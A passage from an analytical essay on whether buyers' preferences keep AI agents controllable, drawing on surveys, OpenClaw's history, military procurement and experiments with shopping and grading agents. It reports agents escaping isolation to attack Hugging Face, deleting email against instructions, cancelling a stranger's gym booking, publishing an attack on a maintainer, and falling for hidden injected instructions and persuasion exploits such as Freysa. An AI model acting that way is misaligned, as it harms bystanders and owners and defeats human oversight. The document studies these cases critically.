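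If the figures are roughly right, they rule out a collapse in demand but not a smaller loss. For example, if revenue would have reached $75 billion without the incidents, the incidents cost OpenAI $5 billion a year, but an outsider would see only that revenue grew.

Customers also had reasons to think that the Hugging Face attack didn't concern them. OpenAI said it had affected no customer data or products. The model behind most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI later admitted that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, which concerned customers more directly. But the company doesn't use its business customers' data for training, so a retailer with a business account could reasonably have thought its files were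 safe.

Hugging Face remained friendly with OpenAI after the breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and OpenAI gave his company access to models that it restricts to approved security teams.

The attack moved some demand away from tightly restricted models. Platformer reports that Hugging Face couldn't use leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. This is probably because the American companies' safeguards block work that resembles hacking, even when it is defensive. Frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. A company that downloads a model and runs it itself has more control, because no supplier can withdraw or restrict the model. But the developer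 also can't correct or recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

Companies rarely announce that they have cancelled a software contract, so surveys give a better idea of how buyers react to failures, including their own. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its title from the main result of one survey, and four other surveys asked about control as well as failures.

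- Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) covers 1,100 people who make decisions about IT and security.
- Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* covers 3,221 executives in Europe and the Gulf.
- Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl* covers 685 chief information officers in eight countries, whom Harris Poll questioned for the software company Dataiku.
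- IT Brew's *AI agents continue to drive tech industry* covers a poll by Optro, which sells tools for governing AI.

| Source | Failures respondents reported | What they said about control |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | 75% had an AI security problem or warning sign in the past year | 70% let AI take actions that would have needed approval a year ago |
| Market Business News | 80% had an AI incident reach the board or senior leaders | 40% of those changed their AI policy in response |
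| Wprost | 31% had an agent break company rules and harm the business or its customers | 84% said staff create agents faster than the IT department can manage them |
| IT Brew | 34% had acted on improper information from an agent | 45% knew or suspected that agents often go into use without formal approval |

At least 45% of the organisations in the Help Net Security survey must have both had a problem or warning sign and given AI more freedom over the year, because the shares reporting each, 75% and 70%, add up to 145%. The order of events is unknown. Some may have widened an agent's permissions, had a problem and then tightened them a little, while others may have had the problem first and given AI more freedom anyway. Either way, organisations can have problems of this kind and still increase AI's autonomy overall.

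The IBM figures imply that about a third of all the executives' organisations changed their policy after an incident. Market Business News points out that the rest may still have retrained staff or fixed their software. But 75% of executives in the same survey expected agents to have some autonomy over decisions by 2027, and only 37% said their governance could grow with the number of agents. Most of these companies seem to respond to failures but continue with their plans.

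The Dataiku survey suggests why managers don't withdraw agents. Chief executives had told 87% of the chief information officers that their jobs depended on results from AI, and 72% of the officers expected budget cuts if those results didn't appear by the end of 2026. A manager in that position loses something by pausing an agent, even if the company would gain. Wprost reports that this pressure was especially strong in Britain, where the share reporting harmful rule-breaking reached 53%, the figure behind the headline *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026). Something else, such as how many agents British companies use, could also explain the link between pressure and rule-breaking.

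Companies often have trouble tracing failures even inside their own systems. In Britain, only 49% could reconstruct what a rule-breaking agent had done, and 68% of the officers said finding and stopping one would take more than a day. A company that can't tell which agent caused a loss doesn't know which supplier to blame, and other buyers can learn little from a failure that the company itself doesn't understand.

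IBM, Dataiku and Optro all sell products or services for managing AI, so they benefit from findings that companies are losing control of it. Their surveys also count very different events as failures. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to how often agents cause serious harm, but they all show that companies that have had problems are still adding agents.

### Restricting agents instead of replacing them

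So far, publicised failures seem to have led buyers to add controls much more than to abandon agents. There is little evidence that buyers have moved to safer developers. The seven technology leaders in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) list agents' permissions among their challenges for 2027. The market for controls is also attracting sellers. Mint reports that the large IT services companies Tata Consultancy Services, Cognizant, HCL Technologies and Tech Mahindra all describe managing and governing clients' agents as a new business opportunity. IT Brew describes new products from Egnyte and SolarWinds for the same purpose.

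This evidence shows what suppliers hope to sell and what buyers worry about, not how much anyone has spent. The controls that companies choose may also be weak. In the Help Net Security survey, respondents mostly agreed that limiting an AI system's access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Instructions and constraints built into the AI were among the most common choices, although they fail when the AI doesn't follow them.

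Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Help Net Security that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made an agent useful. He said companies therefore plan to lock the agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells software that limits access, but his explanation fits the other findings. Of the respondents' organisations, 62% had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

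Buyers have a sound financial reason to prefer adding a new control to changing supplier. Suppose a retailer's complaints agent saves $30,000 a year in wages and causes $2,000 of losses. After reading about a disaster at another shop, the manager doubles her estimate of the losses to $4,000. By that estimate, the agent still saves the retailer $26,000 a year.

- Dropping the agent would avoid the $4,000 but give up the $30,000.
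- Switching to a rival agent that fails half as often would save $2,000 a year. Connecting it to the shop's systems would cost $10,000, so the switch would take five years to pay for itself.
- A daily limit on total refunds would cost $500 a year in staff time and prevent 90% of the losses, for a net gain of $3,100 a year.

She adds the limit, which cuts her losses to $400 a year. The rival agent would now save her only $200 a year, so switching would take 50 years to pay off. The limit protects her but also removes most of her reason to pay for a better-behaved agent. If many buyers make the same calculation, failures will increase spending on controls and reduce the rewards for developers whose agents obey more reliably.

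This outcome is good enough as long as the controls work. OpenAI's test agents got around restrictions meant to isolate them, and the retailer's limit is much less useful against an agent that can do that. The limit also doesn't help customers whose valid claims the agent refuses.

Customers can easily switch models in products that offer models from several companies, and the makers of those products can see which models customers pick. If OpenAI's share of the work on those products fell after 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, and neither prices nor new releases explained the fall, the publicity probably led some buyers to switch to other developers. If the share held steady, buyers either didn't connect the attack with the product they were using or didn't think the alternatives were any safer.

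## Whether a few risk-tolerant buyers are enough

The case for market safeguards relies on cautious buyers, such as a retailer that adds a refund limit after reading about another shop's disaster. But some people want an agent to see how much it will do unsupervised, and others want one to beat a rival or an enemy. Whether such buyers undermine the case depends on what they can do.

- **Keep highly autonomous agents available.** Somebody goes on making these agents, so anyone who wants one can get one.
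- **Make them common.** The agents spread until a typical buyer uses one or feels obliged to.
- **Cause serious harm while the agents remain rare.** A small number of owners do damage that the cautious majority can't prevent by its own choices.

Motorcycles show that a product with a small share of the market can account for a much larger share of the harm. They have been on sale for over a century and never replaced the car. In the United States they are about 3% of registered vehicles and account for roughly 15% of road deaths, though most of the dead are the riders. An agent, by contrast, may harm people who never chose to be exposed to it.

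### One model, two settings

Serving a small minority is cheap if they use the same product as everyone else. In a hypothetical example, a million customers each pay a developer $500 a year for an agent that costs $300 per customer to run. The remaining $200 per customer goes towards training and staff, which cost the developer $150 million a year. Only 2% of customers, or 20,000 people, want to switch off every request for approval. The other 980,000 contribute $196 million, enough to cover all the training and staff costs.

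The developer can serve the risk-tolerant 2% of its customers by adding a setting. Suppose the setting costs $1 million a year to write, support and defend in court. These customers contribute $4 million a year, so the developer gains $3 million by offering the setting if they would all leave without it. A company that built an agent for them alone would have to recover all its costs from those 20,000 people.

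| | Extra setting on a shared agent | Agent built for the niche alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost the niche must cover | $1 million | $151 million |
| Fixed cost per bold customer | $50 | $7,550 |
| Lowest yearly price, with $300 running cost | $350 | $7,850 |

Few people would pay $7,850 for a product that differs from a $500 one mainly by asking fewer questions. If the products share a model, though, cautious buyers can sustain a niche for bolder agents without knowing it exists.

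If a scandal involving the setting drove away more than 15,000 cautious customers, about 1.5% of them, the developer would lose more than it gained and should withdraw the setting. Customers' muted reaction to the Hugging Face attack suggests that few would leave, although OpenAI told them that the attack hadn't affected its products. If only 5,000 of the bold customers would leave without the setting, it would just break even.

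Even if the model's developer doesn't offer the setting, someone else can write software that connects to the model and leaves out the questions. Risk-tolerant buyers then have to cover only the cost of that software, which volunteers may write for free.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free and open-source personal agent, began in much this way. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram, and can read email, run commands and change files. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a name Anthropic complained was too close to Claude. It was renamed Moltbot on 27 January after the complaint, and OpenClaw three days later. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

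Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes OpenClaw as software that uses an existing AI model as its brain and gives it "hands". Users choose the model. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*, a page from a service that passes requests to many companies' models, listed 390 models in use with it in May 2026 and ranked it second among all apps by daily use. Other customers were already helping to pay to train many of those models. Volunteers wrote much of OpenClaw itself. Its developers counted 933 contributors to version 2.0, released on 30 August, including 569 who had never contributed before.

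According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw takes the initiative based on what it knows about its user's life and wishes. The security firm Snyk collected testimonials from people who said they ran entire companies through it. In the developers' own, more modest example, an agent watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and sends a message when homework is due. The agent has wide permissions and nobody approves each step, but every email is a bounded task. OpenClaw is therefore good evidence of demand for autonomy but much weaker evidence of demand for open-ended goals.

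OpenClaw grew very fast and then slowed. On GitHub, where developers share code, users can bookmark a project with a star. OpenClaw had 247,000 stars by 2 March 2026, and Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release* gives 388,000 around the time of the August release. It gained roughly 75,000 stars a month at first and 25,000 a month afterwards. People rarely remove a star, so the total can keep rising while use falls. The Information reports a peak of 500,000 downloads a day through npm, a tool for installing software. As Amplifying's *npm downloads* explains, such figures count installations, and one automated system can install the same package thousands of times. Nobody outside the project can say how many people use OpenClaw, and the project may not know either.

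### Security problems

Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying OpenClaw in late February when it began deleting her email. It deleted hundreds of messages, according to Techzine. She had told the agent to check with her before acting, but the software lost that instruction when it condensed its record of a long session. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. An ordinary user can hardly expect to do better than someone with her job.

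Many owners also left their agents reachable from the internet. Techzine reports that simple scans found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations in January and hundreds of thousands two months later. A stranger can't necessarily get into an installation that a scan finds. But *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs that found hundreds of control panels open to the internet and leaking complete configuration files, including the keys to other services.

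The marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, called skills, gave criminals another opening. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June, in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, that they had placed several harmful skills there, including two designed to steal information from Macs.

*ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify autonomous agents, collects some of the advice security companies gave about OpenClaw. Microsoft advised against running it with one's main work or personal accounts and recommended, at minimum, a separate virtual machine with limited credentials. Trend Micro told companies to treat it as strictly as they would a server that customers depend on. *ASTELD* argues that OpenClaw's security problems come from basic design choices, including an unvetted marketplace and passwords stored as plain text, so separate patches can't fix them.

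### Who restricted it

Employers restricted the agent within weeks. In January, Jason Grad, who runs a technology start-up, told his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts, according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, which relays a Wired report. A Meta executive told his team they could lose their jobs for putting it on their regular work laptops. By 8 February, the South Korean search company Naver, messaging company Kakao and second-hand marketplace Danggeun had also restricted it, Financial News (2026) reports.

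China's central government followed in March. The Indian Express' *China warns state agencies, banks against installing apps running OpenClaw*, which draws on Bloomberg, says state bodies and some of the largest banks received notices not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some notices also covered personal phones on company networks and the families of military personnel, while others only required prior approval. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* adds that official guidelines told other users to grant minimum permissions, avoid administrator accounts and keep logging on.

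That month, Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications. In Shanghai, 60-year-olds queued at events where technicians from companies such as Tencent installed OpenClaw for them. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told Bloomberg that adoption was outpacing even China's fast-moving regulators.

These restrictions mostly fit the prediction about careful buyers. The organisations that imposed them owned the devices and data at risk, so they would have borne much of the loss. Kakao, for example, barred OpenClaw from its own network to protect its information, but by early May it had linked its developer platform to OpenClaw, as Digital Today reports. Any resulting losses may now fall on the customers who connect it.

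### What larger companies copied

OpenClaw's abilities spread to other agents, although OpenClaw itself didn't become the standard. Anthropic gave its Claude agents the power to operate a person's computer, take instructions through messaging apps and run routine jobs on a schedule. The Information points out that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by default asked before editing files and ran in a virtual machine separate from the main operating system. Users could get most of what made OpenClaw popular with less trouble and more protection. Techzine thinks this is largely why the excitement about OpenClaw faded.

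Naver's choices are consistent with that. After barring OpenClaw, it deployed Claude Code across its whole engineering organisation, according to Anthropic, which has an interest in publicising its customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a desktop product based on OpenClaw.

A few risk-tolerant buyers can change what most buyers choose without making them more tolerant of risk. Early users showed that people wanted an agent that acts through their own accounts, and they ran into many of the dangers themselves. Jeff Stewart of SolarWinds, a software company that sells protection against destructive agent behaviour, told IT Brew that OpenClaw had changed how companies think about agents because it was both very powerful and capable of such behaviour.

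Employers' enthusiasm for AI also pushes staff towards agents. Mann and Holmes report in *Meta Officially Ties Employee Performance to AI Usage* that Meta has tied employees' performance assessments to their use of AI. An employee there might get in trouble either for using OpenClaw or for not using AI at all.

Some of the controls in the larger companies' versions haven't lasted. Anthropic, for example, has since made automatic approval the default in Claude Code. The risk-tolerant minority may therefore have sped up a move towards autonomy that was under way anyway, but agents were improving over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much difference these buyers made.

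### Harm to strangers

OpenClaw agents don't need to be common to harm people who have never heard of them. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, rejected an agent's code contribution, and the agent published a blog post attacking him for "prejudice" (Willison, 2026). In another case, an agent working for a member of an Australian gym found that the booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It removed the stranger at the top of a waiting list and reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third. The gym agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary commercial model that many cautious companies also used (Willison, 2026).

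The gym member gained a place and the stranger lost one, which is a simple negative externality. The member had no financial reason to restrain the agent, and other buyers couldn't have protected the stranger by running the same model with stricter permissions.

Both harms were small, but a small group can also cause most of a large harm. Suppose each of the 20,000 bold customers has a one in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that costs outsiders $10 million, and each of the 980,000 cautious customers has a one in a million chance. The bold group causes about 20 accidents a year and the cautious group about one. The bold 2% of customers therefore cause about 95% of the damage, and making the cautious majority more careful would barely reduce the total.

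These numbers are invented, and the gap between the groups might be much smaller. If bold users were only ten times as likely to have accidents, they would cause about 17% of the damage. Researchers could estimate the real gap if incident reports recorded which permissions an agent had, but few do.

### Agents that pay their own way

Some cryptocurrency projects make lack of control a selling point. People who put money into a shared fund may worry that its owner will steal it, and a program that no owner can overrule addresses that worry. Crypto also suits agents because they can open a wallet without identity documents.

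In November 2024 the creators of an agent called Freysa gave it a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to release the money, then charged people a fee to send messages trying to persuade it otherwise. The sender of the 482nd message won about $47,000 by convincing Freysa that its command for sending money was meant for receiving it. The case shows that an agent can still give in to other people after its owner has given up control of it.

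Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X, promoted a token whose total market value passed $1 billion in late 2024. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, has said that he reviewed its posts, so it was less independent than its reputation suggested. Its wealth also came from speculators buying a novelty. An agent that had to support itself through useful work would need to earn more than its computing cost, and the shop-running experiments at Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that this is hard. If agents managed it, buyer demand would matter less, because an agent that earned $1,100 a month and cost $1,000 to run could cover its own costs even if nobody wanted to own it.

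### Armed forces

A single defence ministry can pay for an entire product, so it doesn't need a cautious majority of buyers to share the cost. It also has an unusual reason to remove people from decisions. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides use drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target. A drone that waited for approval at that point would miss. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

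In early 2026 the US defence department demanded that its AI suppliers allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary but said current models weren't reliable enough. The department replied that it had no plans for either use, and that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

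At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said also contained safeguards. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

A powerful buyer punished a developer for insisting on a limit, which is the sort of pressure Hendrycks fears. But the dispute was over whether the developer or the principal sets the limits, and the department wasn't asking for weapons that nobody could control. Commanders have strong reasons to want systems that obey them, since a drone that ignores an order to turn back may kill their own troops. Neither the developer nor the principal represents the civilians near a target, who suffer much of the harm from a mistake.

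### Laboratories as their own customers

AI laboratories also use agents that no customer has chosen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, which it defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The developer is then also the deployer and the principal.

Stix and colleagues expect in-house use of AI agents to grow for two reasons. AI researchers are a laboratory's scarcest and most valuable workers, so an agent that does their work may be worth more in-house than as a product. A laboratory whose agents speed up its research also gets better agents sooner, and could pull further ahead of its rivals. It may therefore sell less of its best technology. A system used only in-house may also have different permissions and fewer safeguards than the version customers get.

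"AI Behind Closed Doors", published in April 2025, said that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, and that outsiders knew little about it. It recommended testing systems for hidden aims before internal use, limiting who may use them, and setting up a board to oversee these decisions. Laboratories have since taken some steps, such as OpenAI adding a monitor to its long-running model. But about 700 agents were enough to break into Hugging Face, and they had no buyers.

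Customers still have some indirect influence, because a laboratory that hopes to sell a later version has reason to fix the faults it notices in-house. Conversely, traits that make an agent valuable to researchers, such as persistence, can carry over into products built from the same model.

### Do niches stay small, or learn caution?

Defenders of the market argument can point out that OpenClaw's growth slowed as soon as larger companies offered similar abilities with better protection. Most people don't want to keep a spare computer just to contain their agent, as some OpenClaw users do. This is a good reply to the claim that a minority will make such agents common, but it doesn't help people harmed by the agents that minority uses, such as the man on the gym's waiting list.

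Policing can reach further, but only where someone has authority. An employer can ban software from its laptops and a state can ban it from its offices, but neither can easily stop a person at home from running free software with a downloaded model. Governments are also poorly placed to police the armed forces' demand for autonomy, since governments are the ones buying it.

Niches may also adopt controls as they grow, and OpenClaw has done so to some extent. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it under an initiative run by OpenAI, so a large developer helped make this risk-tolerant niche safer. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own account, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them serious and none critical. The developers fixed all those that needed action. One lesson was that withdrawing an agent's access should take effect at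 once, even in the middle of a task. The project made this improvement in controllability even though many users had already adopted OpenClaw without it.

The defaults have changed less. Version 2.0 made OpenClaw much easier to install, but it still left the isolated environment for untrusted code off by default and stored passwords unencrypted. Careful users can now protect themselves better, but the easier installation brings in people who won't know they need to. In November, Perry (2026) was still warning companies about OpenClaw in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*.

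## When the buyer is another AI agent

The argument that buyers favour controllable agents depends on people doing the buying. A retailer that lets its complaints agent hire couriers has handed some of its purchasing to software, which may not select for the same qualities.

Some AI agents now buy goods for people. Others choose the software they use in their work, including other agents. AI systems also score models' answers during training and do some of the research behind new models, so they influence which agents buyers can choose from.

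### What shopping agents respond to

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had three AI models buy from it. Each model saw a page of eight similar products, such as staplers, in two rows of four, and had to pick one that would suit a typical person. For each of eight product types, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions at random, varying the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and giving some products badges.

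They then estimated how much each feature multiplied the odds of a purchase. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises its odds to 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24%. The table shows what other changes do to a product that starts at 10%.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
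|---|---|---|---|
| Gains an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Position also mattered a lot. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had about the same effect as halving its price, and telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A retailer's agent could therefore start buying from different suppliers overnight, even if neither the retailer nor the suppliers had changed anything.

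Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, once by 23.6 percentage points, and showed no clear change in the rest.

People respond to badges and page position too, and the study had no human group for comparison, so it doesn't show that agents shop worse than people. Its most useful result for the question of control is that the newest models almost always followed instructions that set a budget or asked for a certain colour or brand. An agent will probably respect a requirement that its principal states and the page displays, but badges, ratings and position may outweigh an unstated requirement, if the agent considers it at all.

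### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with agents on both sides, whereas in the mock shop only the buyer was an agent. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, gave each customer's agent a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating, and told it to find the lowest-priced offer that met every requirement. The restaurants' agents answered questions and sent offers. In another version, the agents traded building contractors' services.

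The customers' agents seldom compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Customers also tended to do worse when their agents had more choice. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, their total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Some businesses in the simulation advertised fake awards or hid fake instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. The hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of this manipulation, but in some conditions it took the first offer every time rather than comparing offers.

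When buyers' agents tend to accept the first offer, sellers gain by letting their own agents answer without asking anyone. Suppose two courier firms charge the same price, but one firm's agent quotes at once while the other's waits a minute for a dispatcher to approve each quote. If customers' agents accept the first offer 80% of the time, the faster firm gets four times as much work, and its rival will soon be tempted to drop the approval. Courier agents then become more autonomous, although no customer asked for this or would have minded waiting a minute.

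This is probably the clearest way AI buyers could erode control, but it is easy to fix. A developer can tell its agent to collect three offers before choosing, or a marketplace can hold all offers and release them together. Bansal and colleagues tested fairly simple agents running on models from 2025, and the results depend on the set-up. For example, the order of search results had little effect on GPT-4.1's choices in their market, but the model strongly favoured the first column in the mock shop.

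### Text written by AI

The wording of an offer can sway an agent too. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) paired texts written by people with texts AI models had written about the same thing. The texts were advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five AI models saw each pair in both orders and recommended one of the two items. Research assistants who didn't know which texts came from a model also chose between the items in some of the pairs.

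| How often each chose the AI-written version | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertisements by GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries by GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Product advertisements by GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

People preferred the AI text less often than the models did, which suggests that the models weren't simply choosing better writing. Laurito and colleagues conclude that AI buyers may discriminate against people who can't or won't pay for help with their writing. In a more speculative scenario, agents would mostly trade with one another and leave people out. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which shares an author with the Laurito paper, raises a similar concern. However, the human comparison was small, with 13 human assistants in total and six for each set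 of texts.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether each model favours its own writing over other models', and apparently it doesn't. On products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three datasets, the advantage for a model's own text was about two points, which could easily be chance. The data would probably have revealed an advantage of four points or more but can't rule out a smaller one.

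Other research points the other way. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied models that screen job applicants. According to the version of its abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models consistently preferred résumés they had written themselves to those by people or other models, with a self-preference of 68% to 88% for the main models tested. Xu and colleagues have since revised the paper. Żatuchin interprets the wider research as showing that self-preference is real but small, varies between models and comes largely from style.

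In a market for agents, a preference shared by all models matters more than self-preference, because it lets a seller write one description that appeals to every AI buyer. A courier firm with a well-controlled agent and a clumsy, human-written advertisement could lose to a firm with a worse agent and a fluent one. The first firm can easily fix this by having a model rewrite its advertisement, but once every firm has done so, the wording no longer helps a buyer tell them apart.

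### Agents that choose software

An agent often has to pick a tool in the middle of a task. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. According to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), the application sends the model the user's request along with each tool's name, description and required input format, and the model picks a tool from that information alone.

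Providers write the descriptions of their own tools, and *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) argues that when several tools do the same job, a model chooses among them mainly by the quality of those descriptions. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) measures how a description's wording shifts a model's choice and tests a remedy that the operator of a tool registry could apply. It warns that providers could use the same measurements to attract more agents. A provider can also write "stops immediately on request" in a description even if that is false, and a model that sees only the description can't check.

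People still influence the choice here, because the model can choose only among tools that somebody has connected. Coding agents have more freedom because they can install software themselves. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 requests such as "add user authentication" in four new software projects, without naming any product. They tested three models and identified a main choice in 2,073 cases.

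Claude Code's choices were concentrated. It picked Stripe for 91% of payment systems and GitHub Actions for 94% of the systems that automatically test and release code. It never picked Redux, a popular tool for managing an application's data, as its main choice. Its most common choice overall was to write the component itself, which it did in 12% of cases and every time for user login in the Python project.

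If the agent writes a component itself, no supplier can withdraw it or raise its price, so the company has more control in one respect. But login code is a frequent source of security holes, and nobody outside the company maintains the agent's version. A careful manager might choose either option. In these tests, Claude Code usually made the choice itself, asking questions or requesting permission in only 204 runs, about 8% of the total.

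Some of the requests only asked for a recommendation, which a programmer could reject. Ong and Vikati also can't tell whether Claude Code picks a tool because the tool is good or because it appeared often in the training data. They used Claude Code to interpret its own answers, and their firm, Amplifying, sells such measurements to toolmakers. Still, programmers who approve nearly everything their agent proposes are unlikely to reject many of these choices.

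Companies may be able to steer an agent's choice with written instructions. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* lists user-controlled settings among the influences on an agent's choices, along with training data, the project itself and vendors. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned experiment that will test whether instruction files, extra tools and permission settings change what Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build or buy. If instruction files do, a company could write its requirements for control into them.

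### How a preference for control gets lost

In the following invented example, a retail manager cares about control and ends up with a courier agent she can't control, although nobody acts against her wishes.

1. The manager tells her complaints agent to book a courier for each returned table for less than $60. She would like to be able to cancel a booking, but she doesn't think to say so. When she used to ring couriers herself, she just asked.
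2. The complaints agent contacts three courier-booking agents. One of them can't exchange data with the retailer's order system, so it drops out, however good its controls are.
3. Of the other two, one charges $52 and replies at once, and its bookings are final. The other charges $54, lets customers cancel until collection, and replies a minute later.
4. The complaints agent accepts the first offer below $60.
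5. The manager's monthly report lists tables collected at $52 each. It doesn't mention the offer that came a minute later, so she sees nothing to correct.
6. The courier-booking agent hires a driver-scheduling agent in the same way, and the manager doesn't know that this agent exists.

Suppose one booking in 20 is a mistake, and each mistake she can't cancel costs her $100. Final bookings then cost her $5 more on average, so the $52 courier effectively costs $57. She loses $3 on each booking, or $6,000 a year on 2,000 bookings. The market argument relies on buyers like her, who bear the whole loss and would have chosen differently.

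A few words in her instruction would have prevented this. The newest models kept to budgets and brands well in the mock shop, so a complaints agent told to book only couriers that allow cancellation would probably do so. But in a chain of agents, each one also has to pass the requirement on. If each passes it on nine times out of ten, it reaches the fifth agent's supplier only 59% of the time.

Companies had this problem long before AI, because purchasing departments also buy the cheapest acceptable product and forget what the staff who will use it wanted. In some ways an AI buyer could do better than human buyers. A person trying a new product might press the stop button two or three times. An agent could make 200 test bookings overnight, cancel each at a different stage and compare the suppliers' records. If someone asked for these tests, they would give buyers evidence about controllability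 that they mostly lack today.

The experiments so far don't show which way this will go, because none of them varied how controllable the products were. Researchers could test this by adapting the mock shop to offer agents pairs of similar services, one of which can be stopped halfway through a job, and mentioning control in only half of the instructions. If agents whose instructions didn't mention control chose the stoppable service about as often as people do, delegation would matter much less than the example suggests.

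### AI systems that grade and build models

AI systems have an earlier and larger influence through training than through shopping. A developer can have a model produce two answers to the same request, have a second model pick the better one, and adjust the first model to produce more answers like it. The second model is in effect choosing between two versions of a product. In terms of the Price equation, its choices act through the developer's revisions, before customers compare products.

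A slight bias makes a shopping agent's purchases slightly worse, but the same bias in a grader affects a huge number of comparisons, all of which the new model learns from. If a grader tended to prefer answers that finish the job over ones that stop at a restriction and report back, training would produce a more persistent model, with the side effects that OpenAI found in its long-running model. A developer can instruct the grader to reward stopping, and has reason to, but must think of the case first.

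Factors unrelated to quality can also sway graders. In the runs where Laurito and colleagues recorded which text came first, Żatuchin found that the order decided about 40% of the pairs for a typical model. A developer can cancel out this effect by showing each pair in both orders, as Laurito and colleagues did. This doesn't cancel out a preference for fluent AI prose, which favours the same text in either position.

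AI systems are also doing more of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a bias in favour of AI work could inflate the figure, and no outsider has checked it. Humans also supervised the work. The figure is weak evidence of who decided what the work was for, since a model could lead a quarter of the projects while people chose every project and decided which model to release.

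Those decisions keep human preferences relevant for now, because a company has to satisfy somebody to sell its next model. The danger comes from using AI at several stages at once. If AI graders shape a model, AI systems do the research that improves it, and other agents choose it by price and speed, the first person to judge the result may be a customer who sees only whether her table was collected.

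### What keeps people in charge

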